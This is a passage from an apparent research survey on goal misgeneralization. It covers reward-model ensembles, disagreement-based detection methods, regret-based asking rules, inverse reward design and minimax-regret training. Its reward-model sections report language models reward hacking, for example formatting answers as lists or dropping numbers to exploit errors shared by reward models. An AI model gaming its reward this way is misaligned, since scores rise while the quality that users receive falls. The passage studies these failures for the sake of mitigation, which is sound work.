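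Even with perfect sampling from the posterior, ten samples would miss the intended goal 90% of the time if it has 1% of the posterior weight.

### Ensembles of reward models

The most direct application to goals is in training language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to earn a high score from it. The reward model is a learned goal, and many different goals fit the same preference data. If the language model finds answers that score well but that people wouldn't like, this is called *reward hacking*. The score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

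In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The first took the average. The second, worst-case optimisation, took the lowest score, much like the cautious planner that judges each plan by its worst case. The third subtracted a penalty that grew with the variance between members. When the language model generated up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the best score, the second and third methods showed no overoptimisation, but averaging led to overoptimisation when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the second and third methods also needed a small KL penalty to eliminate overoptimisation.

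Many ensembles share most of their weights to save computation. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output heads earned about the same gold reward as three separate networks. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads on a single frozen model of about two billion parameters. Together the heads have 20,480 trainable parameters, about 0.001% of the total. Like the classification heads in Khosravani's method, they can differ only in how they combine the same features. LoRA ensembles allow more variation because they add small trainable adjustments inside each copy of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate heads.

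A match on the gold reward is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the three-head experiment, the gold model was a larger model from the same family as the reward models it was used to evaluate. If all of them score responses higher for some feature that people don't care about, the test won't detect it.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members started from the same pretrained network but had different fine-tuning seeds. In the other, each member had its own pretraining run. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the ensembles with separate pretraining generalised better.

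The BERT experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest why. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, then measured how far the 100 networks relied on gender stereotypes about professions when working out whom a pronoun refers to. Networks from the same pretraining run tended to cluster together, so part of the bias was in place before fine-tuning. The 100 networks therefore provide fewer than 100 independent draws. Suppose pretraining alone decides which goal a network will learn, and 10% of pretraining runs lead to the alternative. If all 100 networks were pretrained separately, the chance that none would learn the alternative is about 0.003%. With five pretraining runs and 20 fine-tunings of each, the chance is 59%, the same as with only five separately pretrained networks.

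Separate pretraining didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the reward models shared some errors. In the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, the language models learned to format helpful answers as lists, copy more of the source text into summaries, and leave out numbers when the reward was for factual consistency. The reward models had all learned from the same preference data, so if people happened to prefer answers with lists in those data, every reward model could learn to favour lists, whatever its seed.

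Suppose each reward model overrates a certain answer by 3 points, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging 100 models reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 0.01 but leaves the shared 3-point error unchanged. Taking the lowest of ten scores reduces the overrating by only about 0.15 points. Because the models agree closely, a test for disagreement wouldn't trigger a question. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that if the models' errors are unbiased, optimising an ensemble of n models approaches the result of optimising the true reward at a rate of 1/√n. If the errors share a bias, it approaches the behaviour that the biased average favours.

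Using models from different developers doesn't reliably prevent this pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The experiment averaged the evaluators' scores, so it doesn't show how well a worst-case rule would have done.

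*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that different seeds or models don't guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimisation reaches. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits an error common to all the reward models. A check of 100 random answers would have a 1% chance of including such an answer. A system that generates 12,500 answers and keeps the one with the best score has a 71% chance of generating at least one, and it will keep one if the error is large enough. The ensemble then agrees on the output because its members share the error that led the system to select it.

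## Searching for alternatives that an ensemble misses

Networks trained with different random seeds can all learn the same easy rule, so finding a harder rule that also fits the data may take a deliberate search. For simple hypothesis classes, the two-fit test does this by trying each possible label in turn. For neural networks, researchers add a term to the training loss that favours disagreement on new inputs. Researchers mostly want to find one network that works well in a new setting, but an agent could keep all the networks and ask a human whenever they disagree.

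### Training for disagreement

Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can fit the labels by looking at the animal or at the background, and only a picture such as a cow in the desert separates the two rules. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this example to explain their method, DivDis. It needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from the new setting:

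1. Build a network with one shared body and several small output layers, called heads.
2. Train every head to predict the labels in the training data.
3. At the same time, make the heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs as close to statistically independent as possible.
4. Keep the share of each label in a head's answers near an expected share, so that no head gives one answer to everything.
5. Ask a person to label the inputs on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

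Steps 2 to 4 amount to minimising

Σ training loss + λ₁ · Σ mutual information + λ₂ · Σ label imbalance

where the mutual information is between the answers of two heads, summed over all pairs, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would still be using the same feature.

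They tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land, in a version where the background always matched the bird during training. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of the ensemble's two networks raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to use the bird. On the pictures of a digit above a vehicle, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had used to show that networks ignore the vehicle, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, while other methods did no better than chance. One label was enough to pick the right head. DivDis did worse on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where it reached 55% on the hardest group and the best competing method, tuned with extra labels, reached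 81%.

D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), trains separate networks one after another. The first network learns from the labelled data as usual. The second minimises

training loss + α · A

where A measures its agreement with the first network on the unlabelled inputs. With two labels, 0 and 1, and p₁ and p₂ for the two networks' probabilities,

A = −ln(p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0))

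averaged over those inputs. At the ledge in CoinRun, suppose the first network gives "run on" a probability of 0.99. If the second does the same, A is 3.9. If the second gives "climb" 0.99 instead, A is only 0.02. A third network would have to disagree with both. Training the networks in sequence keeps the simplest rule in the ensemble, whereas training them together tended to produce two more complicated ones.

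The table shows the accuracy of the better of two D-BAT networks, chosen on labelled validation data. In the first three datasets, an easy feature such as colour matched the label perfectly in the training data and was random in the test data. The last column gives results when the unlabelled inputs came from somewhere other than the test setting.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | D-BAT with unlabelled test inputs | D-BAT with other unlabelled inputs |
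|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12% | 90% | 90% (five digits instead of ten) |
| Digit above clothing | 53% | 95% | 89% |
| Digit above vehicle | 50% | 73% | 58% |
| Waterbirds, original version | 86% | 89% | not tested |
| Camelyon17, tumour images from a new hospital | 80% | 93% | 89% |

DivDis reached 90% on Camelyon17. On Office-Home, a set of household objects in different visual styles, D-BAT made almost no difference.

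### How easily a network learns to disagree

A search for disagreement can also show whether a batch of new inputs is unlike the training data. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built such a test, the Detectron, by adapting Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees:

1. Train a classifier f on the labelled data.
2. Train another classifier to fit the same data while disagreeing with f on the new batch.
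3. Remove the inputs on which it disagrees, and repeat step 2 on the rest, with up to five classifiers in all.
4. Record the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed with f.
5. Do the same with 100 batches of unseen inputs from the original distribution, and raise an alarm if the new batch has a higher share than 95 of them.

Each new input in a batch of n has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so that disagreement does not reduce accuracy on the training data. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 50/51 as much as fitting one training label.

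In a direct comparison, searching for disagreement revealed changes in the data far more often than relying on random seeds to produce it. With ten images from a new hospital and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an ordinary ensemble's disagreement revealed the change in 10% of trials, and the Detectron's revealed it in 97%. For ten heart patients from different countries, the figures were 2% and 24%. The alarm applies to the whole batch, so an agent at a single screen would still need to check which inputs the classifiers disagree on. In an experiment with photographs, f's accuracy on the remaining inputs rose as the Detectron removed those the classifiers disagreed on, which suggests that it tends to remove f's mistakes first.

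*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss for step 2 is flawed when there are more than two labels. The loss pushes the second classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the labels that f did not choose. Suppose there are five labels and, for some kind of input, agreeing with f has a weight of 1 and disagreeing a weight of 2. The classifier should disagree, but the loss is lowest when f's label gets a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four gets 1/6. f's label is still the most probable, so the search misses the alternative. The paper replaces the loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of f's label, and proves that this removes the problem given unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier. On the heart data with five levels of severity and ten patients per batch, the new loss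 raised the chance that the test ranks a shifted batch above an unshifted one from 82% to 91%.

### Concept extrapolation on CoinRun

The company Aligned AI applied a search of this kind to the original example of goal misgeneralization. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company's algorithm, ACE, compared the first 50 steps of 50 levels with a moved coin, without any rewards, with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A person could then choose between two pictures, each typical of a high score under one candidate. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward. The company calls this *concept extrapolation*.

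| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the candidate | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, comparing gains over random moves of 16.2 and 3.6 percentage points. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They also write that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralization, but their only evidence is this one game. Stuart Armstrong, the company's cofounder, told Fortune (2023) that they had already made good progress with half as many examples and aimed to need none.

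Others have confirmed only part of this. Langosco and colleagues had found that ordinary agents run past the coin, and Aligned AI saw the same behaviour under a different scoring method. The evidence for the improvement comes from the company's own experiment. ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how ACE arrives at its two candidates, so outsiders can't repeat the work from the description, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. DivDis and D-BAT have public code, which Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reran for *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*.

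### An unrestricted network agrees on nothing new

A large enough network can fit its training data and give any answer on other inputs. For example, it can still fit the CoinRun data if someone adds the ledge screen with the label "climb", "run on" or "stand still". The two-fit test would therefore put every new input in the disagreement region, and an agent that required unanimity across the full version space would ask about every new screen.

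Collecting many diverse networks doesn't solve this. Twenty new yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible sets of answers, and Benoit and colleagues point out that an unrestricted class contains a hypothesis for each set. They also prove that a large, diverse collection can be useless. Suppose the right answer to each of four new questions is "yes". Six networks each answer "yes" to a different pair of questions and "no" to the other two, and a seventh always answers "no". Any two of the seven agree on at most half of the questions, so the collection is diverse, but no member gets more than half of them right.

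When Ginsberg and colleagues trained their classifiers for too long, the disagreement rate approached 100% even on images from the original distribution, so the test could no longer detect anything. They avoid this by stopping early, for instance while the rate on those images is still about 50%. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if a network can easily tell the unlabelled inputs from the training data, it can disagree on them without learning a different feature. In CoinRun, such a network might go right in ordinary levels and stand still whenever the coin is somewhere else. Large networks found such shortcuts more easily, so the researchers lowered α from 1 to as little as 0.000001 in some experiments.

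So the search has to be limited to certain alternatives. In DivDis the limit comes mainly from the shared body of the network, in D-BAT from the weight α and the tendency of training to find simple rules, and in the Detectron from the number of training steps. Any guarantee then depends on whether the intended goal lies within this limit.

For example, suppose an agent controls the windows of a greenhouse where temperatures range from 0 to 100 degrees. Its mentor has told it to keep them closed at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees and open at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Under a tight limit, the agent considers only rules that switch between "closed" and "open" once. Under a loose limit, it also considers rules with up to three switches, which leaves room for one exception. The mentor also wants the windows open between 21 and 29 degrees, perhaps for an unstated reason, and all temperatures are equally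 common.

| Limit | Temperatures in dispute | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | between 40 and 60 | 80% | 10% |
| Three switches | all except the ten already labelled | 0% | no answers, so no errors |

If one switch is allowed, the agent confidently keeps the windows closed between 21 and 29 degrees, which is 8 of the 80 degrees on which it acts. If three are allowed, there could be an exception between any two neighbouring labels, so the agent always asks. It can't tell from the ten labels which limit is right.

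A smoothness requirement can do better if the mentor gives more labels. Suppose the rules can switch any number of times, but every "open" or "closed" stretch must be at least 5 degrees wide (a stretch may continue past 0 or 100). With the original ten labels, coverage is still zero, because a 5-degree stretch fits between any two neighboring labels. With 26 labels, one every 4 degrees, every such stretch contains at least one label. The labels at 24 and 28 degrees fall inside the exception, only 12 degrees remain in dispute, and the agent has 88% coverage and makes no errors. It would still miss a 3-degree exception that lay between two labels.

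Ginsberg and colleagues give a similar example with curves in the plane, where the true boundary between two labels is quadratic. Straight lines that fit the training data agree even on far-away points. Quadratic curves disagree on the far points but not on near ones, and cubic curves disagree on both. The researchers consider the failure of the simplest class unavoidable for their method, but note that a model too simple for its task often does badly on familiar data too, so people are less likely to deploy it. Poor performance on familiar data is little protection against goal misgeneralization, since an agent with the goal "go right" does perfectly on the original levels.

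The limit is harder to determine for real networks. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and that the best combination differed between datasets. Adding hypotheses didn't make up for a worse combination. With the second-best one on the modified Waterbirds data, D-BAT scored 57.1% on the hardest group with either two or five networks. These scores are for the best network found each time, so asking a person more questions to choose among the networks would not have raised them.

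### Data from the deployment setting

The searches also depend on which unlabelled inputs they get. In tests with digits and vehicles, Benoit and colleagues varied how often the two features pointed to different answers in the unlabelled pictures. D-BAT worked best when they always conflicted, and DivDis when they conflicted half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and both methods dropped to chance as the conflicts disappeared. In another experiment, changing only the unlabelled data reversed which of two architectures did better with D-BAT. The first scored 89% and the second 57% with one set of unlabelled data, but they scored 55% and 77% with the other.

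DivDis pushes two heads towards independent answers on all the unlabelled data, which is awkward for an agent because two goals usually recommend the same move. If 20 of 10,000 unlabelled screens show a coin on a ledge, "go right" and "get the coin" conflict on only those 20. With two equally common moves, independent heads would differ on about half of the 10,000, so an agent that asked whenever they differed would ask thousands of needless questions. Designers could pick out unusual screens first, but they would need a way to recognise them.

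The new setting may also not exist yet. In 2019, nobody could have collected unlabelled examples of pandemic meetings for the scheduling assistant. If the agent collects examples by exploring, it acts before anyone has settled the goal. ACE's exploration, which was mostly moving right, was harmless only because CoinRun is a game.

Related data can sometimes replace unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues got most of D-BAT's improvement on Camelyon17 with images from a hospital in neither the training nor the test data. On images of a digit above a vehicle, they replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled data with frogs, cats and other things, and kept only about a third of the improvement. They prove that D-BAT finds the second of two equally predictive features in a simplified case where the unlabelled inputs contain the features in new combinations.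 Game designers could produce such combinations by shuffling every object in a level, without guessing that the coin matters. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried constructing inputs by altering training examples slightly until the networks disagreed. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, where tiny changes can make almost any two networks disagree.

Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, train networks to disagree on difficult training examples, so they need no extra data. They report better results in new settings on ImageNet, which is much larger than the datasets earlier methods could handle. But when two goals fit every training example equally well, as in CoinRun, the difficult examples don't separate them either, so it is unclear whether the method would expose the second goal.

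Another option is to make "I don't know" the default answer. The online proposal *Ambiguity Detection* would penalise a classifier both for complexity and for the share of all possible inputs to which it gives a definite answer, so that it learns the smallest simple region around its examples. This needs no deployment data, but the safety claim then depends on how the two penalties are balanced. *Ambiguity Detection* includes no experiments and says that measuring the region by sampling is intractable for images.

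## From disagreement about labels to disagreement about actions

Goals are usually expressed as reward functions, and two reward functions can differ everywhere but still lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. An agent should therefore compare the actions its candidate reward functions lead to, rather than the functions themselves.

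### Equal rewards, different actions

An agent stands in the middle of a corridor of seven squares, with a coin at the left end and an exit at the right end, each three steps away. In training, the coin was always at the exit, so "get the coin" and "reach the exit" both fit the data. Each goal gives a reward of 1 at its own end and 0 everywhere else. With a discount of 0.9, a reward n steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ, so from the middle each end is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 under its own goal.

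The two rewards are equal on the five squares between the ends, but on each of them one goal requires a step left and the other a step right. An agent that compared rewards square by square would find no disagreement until it reached an end. Training data can also leave such a disagreement undetected. Skalse and colleagues prove that watching an expert who always acts optimally barely constrains the reward in states the expert never visits. The only limit is that leaving the expert's usual states must not yield a higher return than staying in them.

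Conversely, rewards can differ on nearly every step and still call for the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by ten changes no decision, as long as it is the agent's only reward. A less obvious case is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with Φ = 0 once the level is over, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ by

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the start, so every plan from there changes by the same amount. In the corridor, let Φ be what each square is worth to an agent that wants the coin. The new reward is then 0 for the coin and for every step towards it, and −0.139 for a first step away from it. It looks nothing like the old reward, but an agent that maximises it still walks straight to the coin. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*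 (2024) recalls, this works for any starting point and any effects of the actions.

Other equivalences hold only in one environment. Suppose pressing a button opens a door half the time and sets off an alarm half the time. One reward function gives 1 for the open door, and another gives 1 for the alarm. Pressing the button has an average value of 0.5 under both, so the same behaviour is optimal. If the button is repaired so it always opens the door, the value becomes 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that many kinds of data determine only such averages, and that the reward can then take any value wherever the effects of actions change.

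In an unchanged environment, unlimited data from most of the sources studied is enough to compute an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they can show that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C.

### The regret test

The *regret* of an action is the value the agent loses by taking it instead of the best action. For a reward R, let V_R(s) be the value of the best plan from state s, and let Q_R(s, a) be the value of taking action a and then following the best plan for R. The agent can act if at least one action belongs to the set

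{a : V_R(s) − Q_R(s, a) ≤ ε for every consistent R}

and should ask if the set is empty. With ε = 0, the agent acts only if some action is best under every consistent reward, which is the unanimity rule for actions. A positive ε lets it ignore differences that hardly matter.

If the coin is the goal and the agent in the corridor steps right, it has to come back and reaches the coin after five steps instead of three. The regret is 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139. If a one-way door just to the right of the middle prevents the agent from returning, the regret of stepping right rises to 0.729. Stepping left still has a regret of only 0.139 if the exit is the goal, so with a tolerance of 0.15, the agent would go left without asking.

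Small regrets can add up to a large loss. Standing still for one step has a regret of 0.729 − 0.656 = 0.073 under either goal, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 could stand in the middle forever and lose the whole 0.729. If every action has a regret of at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε here. A tolerance just under 0.01 therefore keeps the total below 0.1. With that tolerance, no action in the middle passes the test, so the agent asks.

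Regret also depends on the units of the reward. If R fits a mentor's choices, so does 1,000R, and under 1,000R the wrong step has a regret of 139. The designers therefore have to put all the candidates on a common scale, for instance by setting each one's best achievable total to 1. They also have to choose ε, and research on goal misgeneralization offers little guidance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but not low reward.

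### Looking beyond the next step

Now add a passage of two squares that leads into the middle of the corridor, and put one-way doors on both sides of the middle. The agent starts at the entrance to the passage, five steps from either end. Walking on is optimal for both goals, so the first step has zero regret and passes the test at any tolerance. But it leads towards the middle, where the agent would lose everything by taking the wrong door. The agent can wait until it gets there to ask the mentor if the mentor can still answer, but if contact breaks off at the entrance, it will have to guess which door to take.

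The test misses this danger because Q_R assumes that the agent will follow the best plan for R from the next step onwards. That plan is different for each R, and the agent can follow only one. It needs to calculate the regret of whole plans, including any questions they contain. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the maximum regret of a plan π as

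MR(π) = max over consistent R of (V_R − value of π under R)

and look for the plan that makes it smallest. At the entrance, V_R is 0.9⁵ = 0.590 under either goal. A plan that settles on one door in advance has a maximum regret of 0.590, and a plan that tosses a coin at the doors has one of 0.295. A plan that asks at the entrance and waits one step for the answer reaches the right end after six steps, so its regret is 0.059 whichever goal is correct. Agreement on today's action is therefore enough only if the agent can still ask before the goals come into conflict.

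The agent can also use maximum regret to decide when to stop asking questions. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards. Each question asked whether the reward for one action in one state was at least a given number. Their method concentrated on rewards that mattered to the current plan or to the plan that could beat it by the most. It found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, although 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Always asking about the most uncertain reward left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but lowered maximum regret more slowly.

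However, *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes finding the plan with the smallest maximum regret as intractable in general. Regan and Boutilier could find this plan exactly only for small problems, though a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

### Inverse reward design

Designers often write a reward function by hand, and an agent could treat it as the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about the goal instead. They assume that a designer picks a reward because it produces good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the true weights on features such as grass and dirt. The probability that the designer writes the weights w̃ is then proportional to

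exp(β · w · φ̃)

where φ̃ counts how much of each feature the agent meets in training when it follows w̃, and β is larger for more reliable designers. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights.

In their experiment, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. Since the robot never meets lava in training, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, and the written reward gives no information about the true weight on lava. The robot samples possible rewards and takes the route whose lowest score across the samples is highest. It drove into lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

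Another version had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the written reward was a linear function of these measurements. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because none of these categories fits lava.

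Worst-case planning needs a common reference point for the candidate rewards, because adding 10 points to every route under one candidate changes no decision under that candidate but can change which candidate gives a route its lowest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average score of the training behaviour to zero under every candidate. Taking the lowest reward separately at each step also helped. One candidate that penalises lava is then enough to lower the score of a step onto lava, whereas a minimum over the whole route needs a single candidate that gives a low reward to every type of terrain.

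Regret needs no such reference point, but minimising it is not always cautious. Suppose that crossing a lava square saves four steps, each with a reward of −1, and that the weight on lava could be anything from −10 to 10. Worst-case planning takes the detour, because the detour loses 4 and crossing might lose 10. But the detour has a maximum regret of 14, since lava might be worth 10, while crossing has a maximum regret of only 6. An agent that picked the plan with the smallest maximum regret would therefore cross. An agent with a regret tolerance of 5 would ask instead, because both routes exceed that limit.

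Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected that asking the designer questions would be key to using the method, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The method still relies on realizability. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) plan for the worst reward among all those that have a given correlation with the written one. They measure the correlation on the states that an existing reference policy visits. Elsewhere nothing limits how bad the reward might be, so a fully cautious agent has to stay where the reference policy goes. In five test environments, including traffic control and pandemic response, their agents had higher worst-case scores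 than an earlier method. But some policies still entered states the reference policy had never visited, and the worst-case scores exclude those runs, so they don't cover the unfamiliar situations in which goal ambiguity matters most. Liu, Sun and Zheng also know of no principled way to choose the correlation.

### Counting surprises

An agent can also learn a person's goals from corrections over many tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that always works for the same person. Each task has a known reward, for example for parking a car. The person also cares about things that stay the same from task to task, such as courtesy to other drivers, and the agent doesn't know these weights. It proposes a plan for each task, and the person accepts it if its regret is at most ε. Otherwise the person is surprised and demonstrates the best plan.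 The agent learns as follows:

1. Enclose all the remaining possible weights in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension per weight.
2. Propose the plan that is best for the weights at its centre.
3. After a surprise, discard the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of the centre, as the demonstration shows, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

Each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, and weights very close to the true ones always survive. For d weights between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is therefore at most

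2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

With ten weights and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,060, regardless of which tasks arrive or in what order. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d · log(1/ε).

If the agent can design the tasks itself, the number of demonstrations grows only as log(1/ε), regardless of d. It gives each state a known bonus and lets the person choose between staying there and moving to a reference state worth zero. The person stays if the hidden reward plus the bonus is above zero. By adjusting the bonuses after each demonstration, the agent can run a binary search on all the states at once, so four demonstrations locate every hidden reward to within 0.1.

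The bound on surprises limits the agent's mistakes but not the number of questions it might have to ask. The agent always follows the centre of the ellipsoid, without checking whether other weights inside it would lead to a different plan. This is safe if the person reviews every plan before the agent carries it out. An agent that had to ask whenever the possible weights led to different plans could need many more answers. For a single weight and ε = 0.001, the formula allows 33 surprises, but an adversary could choose tasks that force about 2,000 questions, much as with thresholds in KWIK learning.

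The agent may also make few mistakes without ever learning the person's goals. If the same task keeps coming back, it can copy one demonstration and make no further mistakes until the task changes. Amin and colleagues prove that two hidden rewards lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant. Even multiplying the hidden reward by ten can change the right behaviour, because the hidden reward for courtesy is weighed against the known reward for parking.

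### Training against the worst case

Designers can also try to remove the ambiguity during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train agents on the levels where the agents' regret is highest. They take the maximum regret over levels for a fixed goal, whereas Regan and Boutilier take it over goals for a fixed environment.

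A level is *distinguishing* if a plan that is best for an unintended goal can do clearly worse on the intended goal than the best plan for that goal. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the best score in each level is 1, an agent that pursues the unintended goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training maximises the average score only approximately, so it may produce such an agent. An adversary that selects levels where the agent has high regret would keep choosing distinguishing levels until the agent's behaviour changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret, the agent's expected regret is at most ε for any mix of the levels the adversary could choose. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

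They tested the idea with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. The last column shows roughly what share of the training levels had to be distinguishing before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

| Usual training level | Unintended goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top-left corner | go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish | 1% |
| Three keys and ten chests to open | collect more keys than needed | 10% |

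So the 2% share of moved-coin levels that corrected agents in CoinRun would have been too small in two of these mazes. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. One adversary replayed the sampled levels with the highest regret, and another also made small edits to them. When it had exact regret figures, the editing adversary worked in all three mazes even if only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

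Exact regret requires the best possible score for each level, which the researchers could compute for small mazes. The practical substitute is the agent's best score so far on that level. This failed in the maze with chests, because an agent seldom gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce. With this substitute, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare or absent, unless the edits could create new ones.

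Training for the highest worst-case score would not solve the problem. An adversary that minimizes the score can pick a maze where the cheese is out of reach, so every agent scores zero and learns nothing. Regret is also zero in such a maze, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not pick it.

The timing of the distinguishing levels may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to find one coloured shape in a maze and then trained on another. After the second stage, they were often still attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked those features. So designers who add distinguishing levels only at the end of training can't assume that the levels will erase an earlier goal.

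Regret-based training also needs a correct reward in the rare levels that the adversary finds. It can teach an agent to prefer the coin to the exit because the game rewards only the coin. But if the designer forgot to penalise lava, driving through it produces no regret, so the training can't teach a robot to avoid it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in such levels. An adversary could then search for levels where the candidate goals conflict, and a human could resolve those conflicts before deployment.

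## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

In the corridor with one-way doors, an agent that takes one wrong step loses all the value of its goal. Most guarantees for learning agents don't protect against such steps, because they limit only the average loss. The usual guarantee is *sublinear* regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the regret per step approaches zero. Agents usually achieve this by trying every action until they know which ones are good, which works only if later gains can make up for early losses.

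*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which an agent can't be sure of avoiding an irreversible mistake. In one environment, the agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it enters a *trap*, where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and its first guess may trap it permanently.

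Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that the environment resets after each episode, or that the agent can reach every state from every other. Some definitions of success avoid it less openly, by comparing the agent with the best policy from wherever it is now. A trapped agent then counts as optimal, because every policy earns 0 inside the trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to become optimal in this sense in every computable environment. They proved that such an agent must explore so thoroughly that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. They proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor instead. In the limit,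 it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

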